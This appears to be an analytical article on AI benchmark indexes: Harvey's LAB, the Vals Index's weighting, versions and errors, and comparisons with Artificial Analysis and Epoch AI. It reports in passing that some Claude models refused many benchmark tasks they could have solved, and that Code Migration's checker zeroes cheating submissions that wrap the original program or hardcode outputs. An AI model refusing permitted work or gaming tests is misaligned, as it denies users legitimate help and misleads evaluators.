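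The LAB ranking shows no sign of such favouritism. Harvey thanks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, for contributing to the benchmark, and Vals's two judges are models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet OpenAI's best model ranks 12th on Vals's board and Anthropic's best ranks 28th. A Google model ranks first, but models from Meta, which Harvey doesn't list as a contributor, take the next four places.

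Harvey's position is more awkward because it writes the tasks, controls the private set, sells legal AI and has now trained a model, Tenet, for the same kind of work. Harvey made Tenet by training Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks built like those in LAB. Tenet completed almost twice as many of the private tasks as Kimi K3, an increase of 9 percentage points. Harvey ran Tenet itself and took the scores for other companies' models from Vals, so its chart combines results from two testers using slightly different harnesses.

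The harness matters even more in Harvey's comparison on APEX-Agents, a benchmark by Mercor. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but used Mercor's published scores for the other models. Harvey discloses that unmodified Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, compared with its published score of 58.8%. Up to 8.7 points of Tenet's advantage over Kimi K3's published score could therefore come from the harness. The arrangement was much better on Mercor's older APEX benchmark, where Mercor ran Tenet on 100 private tasks and did not show Harvey the tasks or the individual scores.

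Harvey can benefit from LAB even if every score is accurate. LAB makes up half of the legal part of the Vals Index, so a laboratory that wants a higher score has a reason to train its models for work that Harvey's customers buy. That incentive is modest because law has a small weight in the index. Better legal models would also help Harvey's competitors.

Vals AI's *Methodology* describes private tests and equal settings, and Vals also limits test runs. These safeguards address different parts of the objection:

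- **Private tests** make it harder for a vendor to prepare answers in advance. They offer less protection when a company being tested wrote the questions, as Harvey did. The Legal Research Bench paper's results also include 200 questions from the validation set, the kind of set that Vals licenses.
- **Limited runs** stop a developer from testing many variants and keeping the one with the luckiest score. They can't restrict Harvey's use of a test set that it already holds.
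- **Equal settings** prevent Vals from giving a customer's model more time or better tools. They have no effect on which tasks Vals includes, who writes the rubric or which products appear in the results.

None of these safeguards deals with vendors that withdraw. Suppose several products are equally good, with a true score of 75%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If every vendor whose product scores below 75% withdraws, the published scores will average about 77.4%. They will overstate how good the products are and how far they lead the lawyers, who can't withdraw.

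A vendor may have other reasons to stay out, such as an outdated test version or a disagreement about the method, so its absence isn't evidence of a bad result. But voluntary participation lets companies publicize the tests that suit them. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* promotes CoCounsel's part in the February study. For newer results, Thomson Reuters (2026) cites its own benchmark, on which attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert reference on nearly 40% of 50 tasks.

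This problem is smaller on Vals's model boards, because anyone can pay to use most models, so Vals doesn't need the developer's consent. For products, Vals could require vendors to agree to publication before they see their scores. Fewer vendors might enter, but readers would know that no vendor had withdrawn because of a bad score.

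## The Vals Index: how weights and versions change the ranking

The Vals Index combines eight benchmarks into one score, which Vals presents as a measure of AI's potential economic impact. On November 25, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 43 models with 70.06%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. This order depends on how Vals weights the benchmarks, which version of each it uses, and how it counts refusals, and other reasonable choices would put a different model first.

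### The formula and its eight components

Vals AI sorts the benchmarks into four sectors and weights each sector by its percentage of US GDP. Benchmarks in the same sector count equally:

| Sector | Weight | Benchmark | The model's task | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 8.0 | Finance Agent v2.1 | Answer questions about listed companies | 26.1% |
| Finance | 8.0 | Excel Modeling Benchmark (EMB) v1.1 | Build financial models in Excel | 26.1% |
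| Coding | 5.6 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on the command line | 12.2% |
| Coding | 5.6 | Vibe Code Bench | Build web applications | 12.2% |
| Coding | 5.6 | Code Migration v1.1 | Rewrite programs in another language | 12.2% |
| Legal | 1.2 | Legal Research Bench | Answer questions on US law | 3.9% |
| Legal | 1.2 | HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Produce legal documents | 3.9% |
| Tax | 0.5 | Tax Agent Bench | Answer questions on US corporate tax | 3.3% |

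The formula is

index = (8.0F + 5.6C + 1.2L + 0.5T) ÷ 15.3

where F, C, L and T are the average benchmark scores in finance, coding, legal and tax, and 15.3 is the sum of the weights.

Fable 5.2's component scores, in the order of the table, are 69.5%, 77.4%, 65.2%, 83.5%, 85.8%, 46.2%, 5.0% and 32.1%. The sector averages are about 73.5 for finance, 78.2 for coding, 25.6 for legal and 32.1 for tax. Multiplying each average by its weight and adding the results gives 587.6 + 437.7 + 30.7 + 16.1 = 1,072.1. Dividing by 15.3, the sum of the weights, gives 70.1, which matches the published score.

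Fable 5.2 does very badly on legal documents and is mediocre on tax, but together those two benchmarks make up only 7% of the index. If it had scored 20 points higher on both, its index score would have risen by 1.4 points.

A sector's effect on the ranking depends on its weight and on how much the models' scores in it differ. Finance has the largest weight, but coding does more to separate the 15 leading models, for which Vals lists component scores. Their finance averages range from 65.8 to 73.5, which makes a difference of 4.0 points on the index. Their coding averages range from 59.9 to 78.2, which makes a difference of 6.7 points.

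### Equal weights put Gemini first

Giving each sector a quarter of the total changes the order completely:

| Model | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | Vals Index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.06 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 69.45 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.23 | 59.5 |
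| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.9 | 73.0 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 68.83 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.3 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 49.2 | 67.37 | 57.6 |

With equal weights, four Gemini models take the first four places, and Fable 5.2 drops to eighth of the 15. Equal weights are no better justified than Vals's, since the 193 questions of Tax Agent Bench would make up a quarter of the score. But a much smaller change, raising only the tax weight from 0.5 to about 1.1, would be enough for Neon to take the lead from Fable 5.2.

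Vals also publishes indexes with different weights, and different models lead them. Its Finance Index includes tax questions and weights the parts of the finance sector separately. In November, Vals AI reported that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen held the top two places on that index. When Vals launched its Legal Index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the main index but ranked 20th on the legal one.

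A company that can use several models doesn't need an overall winner. Choosing the best model for each of the eight benchmarks would give an index score of about 72.3%, only 2.2 points above Fable 5.2 alone. Vals calculated that a router, software that sends each request to one of several models, could beat the best single model by 14 points if it always chose the best model for each task. That figure is an upper limit because Vals picked the best model in hindsight, so it includes every lucky run.

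### GDP share and the value of AI

Vals calls its weighting "a vast oversimplification" but considers it a useful proxy for economic significance. The main difficulty is that GDP measures everything a sector produces, while the value of AI depends on how much of that output comes from work AI can do and how much cheaper or better AI makes that work.

Finance and insurance make up about 8.0% of US GDP and legal services about 1.2%, so finance counts 6.7 times as much in the index. Suppose, using invented fractions, that work like the benchmark tasks produces a tenth of the value in finance, where much of the income comes from lending and insuring, and half of the value in law. That work would then be worth 0.8% of GDP in finance and 0.6% in law, so finance should count only about 1.3 times as much. The index's weights are right only if the fraction is the same in every sector, which is unlikely.

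The sectors also don't match the kinds of work the index tests. Vals uses the information sector as its proxy for coding, but that sector includes telecoms, broadcasting and film. A programmer at a bank counts towards finance, and a lawyer or tax accountant employed by a manufacturer counts towards manufacturing. The weights for law and tax cover only firms that sell those services, so they understate the amount of legal and tax work in the economy. The four sectors together make up 15.3% of GDP, and the index has no tasks from health care, retail or government.

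Even with perfect weights, a percentage point would mean different things on different benchmarks. Code Migration gives partial credit for each test a program passes, while the legal document benchmark gives credit only for a perfect document. On the first version of Code Migration, Claude Fable 5 averaged 60.1% on command-line programs but reproduced only 6 of 120 perfectly. If only perfect programs had earned credit, its score would have been 5%. The scoring rule can therefore affect the index as much as the weights do.

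The weighted index is most useful for comparing models that are far apart. Fable 5.2 beats Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks 15th, in all four sectors, so no choice of sector weights could reverse their order. But Fable 5.2 leads Neon in finance and coding and trails it in law and tax, so their order depends on the reader's mix of work.

### Combined error

Vals AI calculates the standard error of an index from the errors of its components. If component k has weight wₖ and standard error SEₖ, then

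SE of the index = √[ Σ wₖ² SEₖ² ] ÷ Σ wₖ

Each benchmark's weight is its share of its sector's weight. Each finance benchmark has a weight of 4.0, each coding benchmark about 1.87, each legal benchmark 0.6, and the tax benchmark 0.5. If every benchmark score had an error of 2 points, the squares of the weighted errors would add up to about 174. Dividing the square root, 13.2, by the total weight of 15.3 gives an error of 0.86 points in the index.

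The index's error is smaller than the components' errors because a lucky result on one benchmark often offsets an unlucky one on another. But at 0.86 points, it is larger than the 0.61-point gap between first and second place. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has an error of about 1.2 points. A 95% interval then extends 2.4 points on either side, which is more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and any of the next four models. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because all models are tested on the same tasks.

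An error of 2 points for each component is also a little low. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists that model's errors as 2.1 points on EMB, 3.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 3.5 on Legal Research Bench, 3.6 on Tax Agent Bench and 4.8 on the first version of Code Migration. With errors of this size, the index's error would be about 1.1 points.

The formula treats the components' errors as independent. That is reasonable for errors from the choice of questions, since each benchmark has different questions, but less reasonable for problems that affect a model on every benchmark, such as a slow host or an unsuitable effort setting. The error also excludes uncertainty about the weights, which affects first place more than chance does.

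### Seven changes in 2026

Vals changed the index seven times between May and November:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | – | Added Vibe Code Bench as half of coding; dropped CaseLaw, the only legal benchmark, as saturated |
| May 13 | v1.1 | Switched to the harder Finance Agent v2 |
| May 27 | v1.2 | Switched to Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| August 13 | v2 | Replaced CorpFin with EMB and SWE-bench Verified with Code Migration; brought back the legal sector with two new benchmarks |
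| September 25 | v2.1 | Added tax; switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| October 19 | v2.2 | Updated four components; switched tax to all-pass scoring |
| November 23 | Still v2.2 | Regraded Vibe Code Bench |

Most of these changes had good reasons, and the ratio of the finance weight to the coding weight stayed the same throughout. Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), a related index that Vals has since archived, gives the older weights in trillions of dollars. They are 2.0 for finance and 1.4 for coding, the same ratio as 8.0 to 5.6.

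Changing the components had large effects on the scores. From version 1.2 to version 2, Claude Fable 5 fell from 75.15% to 66.04% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 74.82% to 67.21%. Fable 5 went from leading Opus 5 by 0.3 points to trailing it by 1.2.

Kimi K3 lost far more. Its component scores give 74.7% under the version 1.2 formula, almost level with those two models, but it scored 57.81% on version 2. The main reason was its coding average, which fell from about 90% to about 61%. Version 2 replaced SWE-bench Verified, on which Kimi K3 scored 95.1%, with Code Migration, on which it scored 16.1%.

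That 16.1% may not reflect Kimi K3's ability. The model scored roughly 60% on the COBOL programs but 1.5% on the command-line programs, where the older Kimi K2.6 scored 18.0%. Kimi K3 also averaged more than four hours per task, so it may often have run out of time or submitted programs that the grader couldn't build. A faulty run on one benchmark could have lowered its index score by several points.

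Vals sometimes updates the scores in old announcements, which can confuse readers. Its announcement of Opus 5 gives the model's index score as 67.21% in one paragraph and 74.82% in another, without mentioning that the scores come from different versions of the index.

### How Argon lost its lead over Sonnet 5.5

On October 6, Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 68.90%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.04%. On November 25, Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.45% to Argon's 67.37%, a shift of 3.9 points in Sonnet's favor in seven weeks.

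Most of that happened on October 19, when Vals released version 2.2. Sonnet 5.5 then led with 70.85%, and Argon was third with 69.24%. Version 2.2 made five changes:

- Finance Agent v2.1 had new judges and revised questions and rubrics.
- EMB v1.1 had a new judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.
- Code Migration v1.1 ran in a different harness, Pi, and had revised tests.
- HLAB-Vals-1.1 included Harvey's corrections to the private tasks and an updated harness.
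- Tax Agent Bench counted only answers that met every check.

The component scores show which changes mattered. Three benchmarks account for almost the whole shift:

| Benchmark | Sonnet 5.5, before and after | Argon, before and after | Shift towards Sonnet on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 58.1% → 67.3% | 65.4% → 67.7% | 1.8 points |
| Code Migration | 69.8% → 87.4% | 68.2% → 74.4% | 1.4 points |
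| Vibe Code Bench | 92.4% → 80.9% | 91.9% → 75.4% | 0.6 points |

The first two changes came with version 2.2, and the third came with the November regrade. Sonnet almost caught up with Argon on Finance Agent, and this had the largest effect because that benchmark makes up more than a quarter of the index.

On Code Migration, Sonnet gained 17.6 points, while Argon gained only 6.2 and Meta's Wonder Full less than one. A better fit between Claude and the Pi harness could explain the difference, and so could the revised tests. Vals changed the harness and the tests at the same time, so the scores can't show which was responsible.

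None of this is evidence that Sonnet 5.5 improved or Argon got worse. If the new versions are more accurate, the October 6 ranking was wrong and the later one is closer to the truth. But the old ranking looked just as precise, so the new one could also be wrong.

### The Code Migration subset

Code Migration tests whether a model can reimplement a working program in another language. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) describes the first version, which had two parts. The command-line part used 30 open-source programs written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, and the model had to rewrite each one in the other four languages, for 120 tasks. In the other part, the model had to translate 10 programs into Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks and government agencies still use.

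The model works without internet access and submits its program with build instructions. The grader runs hidden tests of the program's behavior, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line task, and the score is the share that pass. A separate checker gives zero to submissions that cheat, for example by running the original program inside a thin wrapper or storing the expected outputs in the code.

Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $113 per task on the first version, or nearly $15,000 for all 130 tasks. To reduce the cost, Vals uses only 50 of the 120 command-line tasks in the index, along with all 10 COBOL tasks. At that rate, the smaller set would cost about $6,800. The command-line tasks count for 75% of the score and the COBOL tasks for 25%, as in the full benchmark.

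Vals chose the 50 tasks by Monte Carlo search, which means trying many random selections and keeping one that closely reproduces the full results. It then measured how far the subset's scores were from the full scores:

| Test | Average error | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, full leaderboard | 0.8 points | 3 places |
| Version 1.0, models held out of the selection | 1.1 points | Not given |
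| Version 1.1 | 1.4 points | 2 places |

The first error is the smallest because Vals selected the tasks to fit those models' results. The held-out models are a fairer test because Vals didn't use their results to select the tasks. The last row is the most relevant to the current index. Even with a new harness and revised tests, models ranked in nearly the same order on the subset as on the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

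The subset's average error of 1.4 points on Code Migration changes the index by only 0.17 points, so using the subset is reasonable. But the error can matter when models' index scores are close. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.58% on the full benchmark when Vals released version 1.1, but its Code Migration score in the index is 78.0%. The difference is worth 0.3 index points, half of Fable 5.2's lead over Sonnet 5.5. Each of the 10 COBOL programs can also move the index by up to 0.3 points.

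### Two Vibe Code scores for Fable 5.2

Vals says that, except for Code Migration, every component score in the index equals the model's score on that benchmark's own board. But in November Vals announced that Fable 5.2 scored 93.77% on Vibe Code Bench, and none of the model's three coding scores in the index matches that. The closest two are 83.5% and 85.8%.

The regrade of November 23 explains the mismatch. The stricter version 1.1.1 lowered Fable 5.2's score from 93.77% under version 1.1 to 83.52%, according to Vals AI. The index uses the lower score, so Vals's statement about the component scores is correct, at least for this model.

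The regrade also explains why Fable 5.2's index score fell from 71.31% to 70.06%. The model lost 10.25 points on a benchmark that makes up 12.2% of the index, which lowers the index score by 1.25 points.

However, Vals didn't record the change in the index's update log, where the last entry is from October 19. The version number is still 2.2, and the formula still refers to version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench. Fable 5.2 therefore has two different "Vals Index v2.2" scores, which readers can tell apart only by date.

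The regrade did not change the order of the leading models that Vals had already tested, but it did change the order further down. Meta's inexpensive Muse Ember lost 19.7 points on Vibe Code Bench and fell from 60.48% to 58.07% on the index. It was ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra and GLM 5.3 before the regrade and behind both afterwards. Someone who compared Muse Ember's score from early November with Terra's from late November would get the order wrong, even though both scores have the same version number.

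### Refusals and fallback models

Fallback models raise some Claude models' scores on the index, as they do on Vibe Code Bench and Terminal-Bench. When Vals tested Claude Fable 5 in June, it had Claude Opus 4.8 take over any task that Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names four benchmarks that this mainly affected, of which only Terminal-Bench was in the index.

Vals has confirmed that it used fallback models for several other Claude models, and in most cases it has published what their index scores would be if the tasks that needed a fallback counted as failures:

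| Model | Index version | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1.2 | 75.15% | 74.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | v1.2 | 74.82% | 74.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v2 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | v2 | 69.22% | 68.89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v2 | 69.69% | About 67.8% |

The adjusted figure for Fable 5 comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Vals gave no adjusted index score for Opus 5.5, so the estimate here uses the model's adjusted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench.

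Counting these tasks as failures changes the order. Opus 5.5 led Sonnet 5.5 by 0.5 points with the fallback, but would have trailed by about 1.1 points without it. Fable 5.1 took first place from Opus 5 in September with a lead of 0.7 points. If Opus 5's refusals affected only Terminal-Bench, as they apparently did on the older version of the index, the two models would have been nearly tied without their fallbacks.

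The fallback models helped Opus 5.5 so much because they usually succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they took over 26 of its 267 attempts, and the drop in its score implies that they passed 21 of them.

The effect on the index is small compared with the effect on science and security benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 5.5 used fallbacks on 217 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, which Vals classes as security work, and would have scored 5.34% instead of 33.59% without them. The index hardly reflects these fields, so readers who care about them need the separate results.

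Vals ran GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol without a fallback and counted their refusals as failures. This did not lower Luna's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it refused one attempt, or on version 4.0, where it refused three. Claude models with a fallback still had an advantage over any model that refused tasks it could have solved.

If Opus 5.5's fallbacks helped about as much as in September, the same adjustment would lower its score on the November board by about 1.8 points and move it from fifth place to seventh. Vals's announcement of Fable 5.2, the leader, mentions neither refusals nor a fallback, so the effect on its score is unknown. If Fable 5.2 depended on a fallback as much as Fable 5.1 did, its score would drop to about 69.0%. Gemini 4 Neon would then be first with 69.2%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 with about 69.1%, a margin far smaller than the standard error.

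## Two indexes, two rankings: Vals AI and Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis also combines its results into one number, the Intelligence Index, and it ranks some leading models very differently from Vals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as second on November 17, 2026, behind Claude Fable 5.2. On November 25, the same model was eighth on the Vals Index, behind three Claude models and four Gemini models.

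The two indexes even rank the older GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in opposite order. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Argon at 50. On the Vals board of November 25, Argon has 67.37% and GPT-6 Astra has 63.55%. A Vals Index score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 3.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The rankings probably differ because the two indexes test different work.

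### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the index came out on October 27. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Evaluation | The model's task | Tasks × attempts | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete office work that ends in a file | 91 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows in business software | 657 × 1 | 5% | Yes |
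| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about a long PDF | 100 × 5 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 × 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on the command line | 66 × 3 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research on the command line | 70 × 3 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% | Yes |
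| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without tools | 3,000 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions without tools | 1,000 × 1 | 10% | No |

The private evaluations add up to 60% of the weight. That figure includes tests with public questions whose answers the makers keep secret.

The scoring rules vary as much as Vals's do. On FrontierCode, built by the coding company Cognition, graders ask whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero. GDP.pdf uses all-pass scoring. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. This leaves more room for scores to rise but makes them look lower.

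AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to Artificial Analysis' index. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, has a weight of 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, so it earns about 2 of those 5 points. The same model made very few material errors in Artificial Analysis' test of legal documents, where it worked from supplied files, so a model that often guesses when answering from memory can still be accurate when it has source documents.

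For agentic tests such as FrontierCode and CritPt, Artificial Analysis runs the models in Stirrup, its open-source harness. On CritPt, Stirrup lets the model run Python code without internet access. As at Vals, every model on the evaluation gets the same harness. Native agents appear on a separate Coding Agent Index, for which Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's new models in Codex.

The index lists models by reasoning effort, which has a large effect on score and cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The range of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores across effort levels grew from 10 points on the previous version of the index to 20 on version 5.

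The two indexes compare as follows:

| | Vals Index v2.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to measure | Potential economic impact | Overall "language model intelligence" |
| Benchmarks | 8 | 9 |
| Weights | Finance 52%, coding 37%, legal 8%, tax 3% | Knowledge work, coding, science and general, 25% each |
| Private tests | 6 of 8 benchmarks | 60% of the weight |
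| Harness | Varies by benchmark, such as OpenHands or Pi | Stirrup for at least some agentic tests |
| Reasoning effort | Varies by model; a separate chart compares settings | Several settings per model, shown beside its name |
| Weight of Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.2% | 10% |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only benchmark that both indexes use, so nearly 90% of each index comes from tests that the other doesn't use. Half of the Artificial Analysis index covers science and general knowledge, which Vals leaves out. More than half of the Vals Index covers finance, which has no category of its own at Artificial Analysis.

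### Where Argon's lead at Vals comes from

The component scores that Vals AI publishes show how each sector contributes to Argon's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Each contribution is the difference between the two models' sector averages, multiplied by the sector's share of the index:

| Sector | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Difference | Contribution to the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 71.3 | 66.6 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
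| Coding | 69.1 | 71.7 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| Legal | 41.0 | 23.3 | +17.7 | +1.4 |
| Tax | 49.2 | 20.7 | +28.5 | +0.9 |

The contributions add up to the published gap of 3.8 points, apart from rounding. Finance Agent contributes 1.9 points, half of the total. Argon's largest leads are in law and tax, where small weights reduce their effect on the gap.

GPT-6 Astra is ahead in coding, the only one of these sectors that is also a category at Artificial Analysis. But with the other weights unchanged, coding would have to make up about three-quarters of the index before GPT-6 Astra caught up with Argon. Weighting the four sectors equally would increase Argon's lead to 12 points. The weights alone therefore can't explain why the two indexes disagree. Artificial Analysis must be testing things at which GPT-6 Astra is better, or running the models differently.

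There is clear evidence of the first. In October, GPT-6 Astra led both science evaluations and came second on HLE-Diamond, while Argon led only AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%. The announcement doesn't give Argon's score on every component, so we can't fully break down Artificial Analysis' 7-point gap in the same way, but we can calculate a minimum for two components. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the third-placed model 58%, so Argon trailed by at least 5 points. On HLE-Diamond, the scores were 64% and 60%, so Argon trailed by at least 4. With weights of 15% and 10%, these two components account for at least 1.2 of the 7 points, and possibly far more.

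### What remains for harness and settings

Vals and Artificial Analysis both run Terminal-Bench 4.0, which helps to separate the effect of their choice of tasks from the effect of how they run them. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon tie on it at Vals, and Carbon leads by 1.1 points at Artificial Analysis. If Artificial Analysis' setup generally favored OpenAI's models over Google's, Astra should have done relatively better there than at Vals. One benchmark can't rule out such an effect on the others, but it supports the view that the choice of tasks causes most of the disagreement between the two rankings.

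Reasoning effort could still explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at "max" and Argon at "high". Vals ran a related model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at "xHigh", so if Argon also accepts that setting, its score of 50 may not be its best. Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between low and maximum effort. Spread evenly over four steps, that gain would add almost 6 points per step, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Argon.

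The harness may also matter, especially in coding. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index, where both ran in Codex. In Vals's shared harnesses, GPT-6.2 Astra averages 75.1 on coding and GPT-6 Astra averages 71.7. The tasks differ too, so these results can't show whether Codex lowered the newer model's score. Running GPT-6 Astra and Argon on Vals's finance tasks in Stirrup, at Vals's effort settings, would measure the harness's effect on the largest part of the gap.

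### Why the scores can't be averaged or subtracted

Argon scores 67.37 on Vals AI's index and 50 on Artificial Analysis's. This doesn't mean that Argon is 17 points better at Vals's work, because the Vals tasks may be easier or their graders may give more partial credit.

Scores are also more spread out at Artificial Analysis than at Vals. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Haiku 5.5 by 13.0 points at Vals and by 29 at Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 scores 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A plain average of the two indexes would therefore give Artificial Analysis more influence.

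Whether GPT-6 Astra or Argon ranks first depends on how the two indexes are combined. Their plain averages are 60.3 and 58.7, which puts GPT-6 Astra ahead. Argon comes out ahead if each gap between them is first divided by the gap between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 on the same index. Argon's lead at Vals then becomes 3.8 ÷ 13.0 = 0.29, and GPT-6 Astra's lead at Artificial Analysis becomes 7 ÷ 29 = 0.24. Other reference models would give other results.

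AA-Briefcase makes the scale harder still to interpret because its scores are Elo ratings. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings measure only how models compare with each other, so they don't translate naturally into a percentage of tasks completed.

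A new version of the Artificial Analysis index can change the gaps between models, as with the Vals Index. For version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped three evaluations, added two and updated three others. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.

### Comparing ranks

Comparing ranks avoids the problem of scale, as long as both lists contain the same models. Thirteen models have both a score on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, given in October or November, and a Vals score from November 25. GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the table is GPT-6 Astra's 57 plus the 5-point gain that Artificial Analysis reported.

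| Model | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI | Rank of 13, Artificial Analysis | Rank of 13, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 70.06% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 66.36% | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 68.83% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 68.70% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 65.07% | 5= | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 63.55% | 5= | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 62.26% | 7 | 8 |
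| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 67.37% | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 60.88% | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 57.04% | 10= | 13 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | 58.07% | 10= | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | 59.66% | 12= | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 32 | 58.40% | 12= | 11 |

The rank correlation is 0.87, so the indexes agree fairly well overall. Argon causes much of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.92. GPT-6.2 Astra's ranks also differ by less than "second and eighth" suggests. Three of the models above it on the full Vals board have no score in the Artificial Analysis announcements, so it is fifth at Vals among these 13. But among the top eight models, which buyers are most likely to be choosing from, the correlation is only 0.63.

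In the table, the two indexes rank each developer's models in the same order, whether Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's, and disagree only about models from different developers. This would make sense if each developer's models share strengths that suit one set of tasks better than the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is not in the table, is an exception. It leads Opus 5.5 by less than a point at Vals but was at least 3 points behind it at Artificial Analysis in October.

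Both companies also found that GPT-6.2 Sol can replace GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. At Artificial Analysis, the two models' scores are equal. At Vals, Sol scores 1.5 points higher and costs $3.18 per test, compared with $21.28 for Astra. Because the two indexes use such different tasks, the results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

Ranks ignore the size of the gap between models. Vals places Carbon and Opus 5.5 second and third in the table, but they are 0.13 points apart. Comparing the two indexes' scores on a shared benchmark shows the size of each gap, and any difference between their scores for the same model has to come from harness, settings, grading or chance. But this comparison covers only the skills that benchmark tests.

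### Epoch AI's common scale

A third approach is to estimate how hard each benchmark is and adjust the scores accordingly. Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method related to the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In a basic version of the method, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

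where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B has a difficulty of 2, and a is 1 for both. One model is run only on A and scores 73%, while another is run only on B and scores 27%. The formula gives both models a capability of 1, even though their raw scores are 46 points apart. Estimating how much harder B is requires scores from models that were run on both benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the models that appear on both boards could provide this overlap between Vals and Artificial Analysis.

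The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. That assumption fits GPT-6 Astra and Argon poorly, since GPT-6 Astra is better than Argon at Vals's coding tasks but 28.5 points worse on tax. Epoch AI's own figures have the same problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, but on a version for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

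It also assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for every model, no matter who ran the test. Epoch AI combines its own runs with scores from official leaderboards and other primary sources, and these can differ for the same model. For example, Anthropic reported 65% for an older Claude model on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. A formula that gives each benchmark a single difficulty would treat part of such a gap as a difference in capability.

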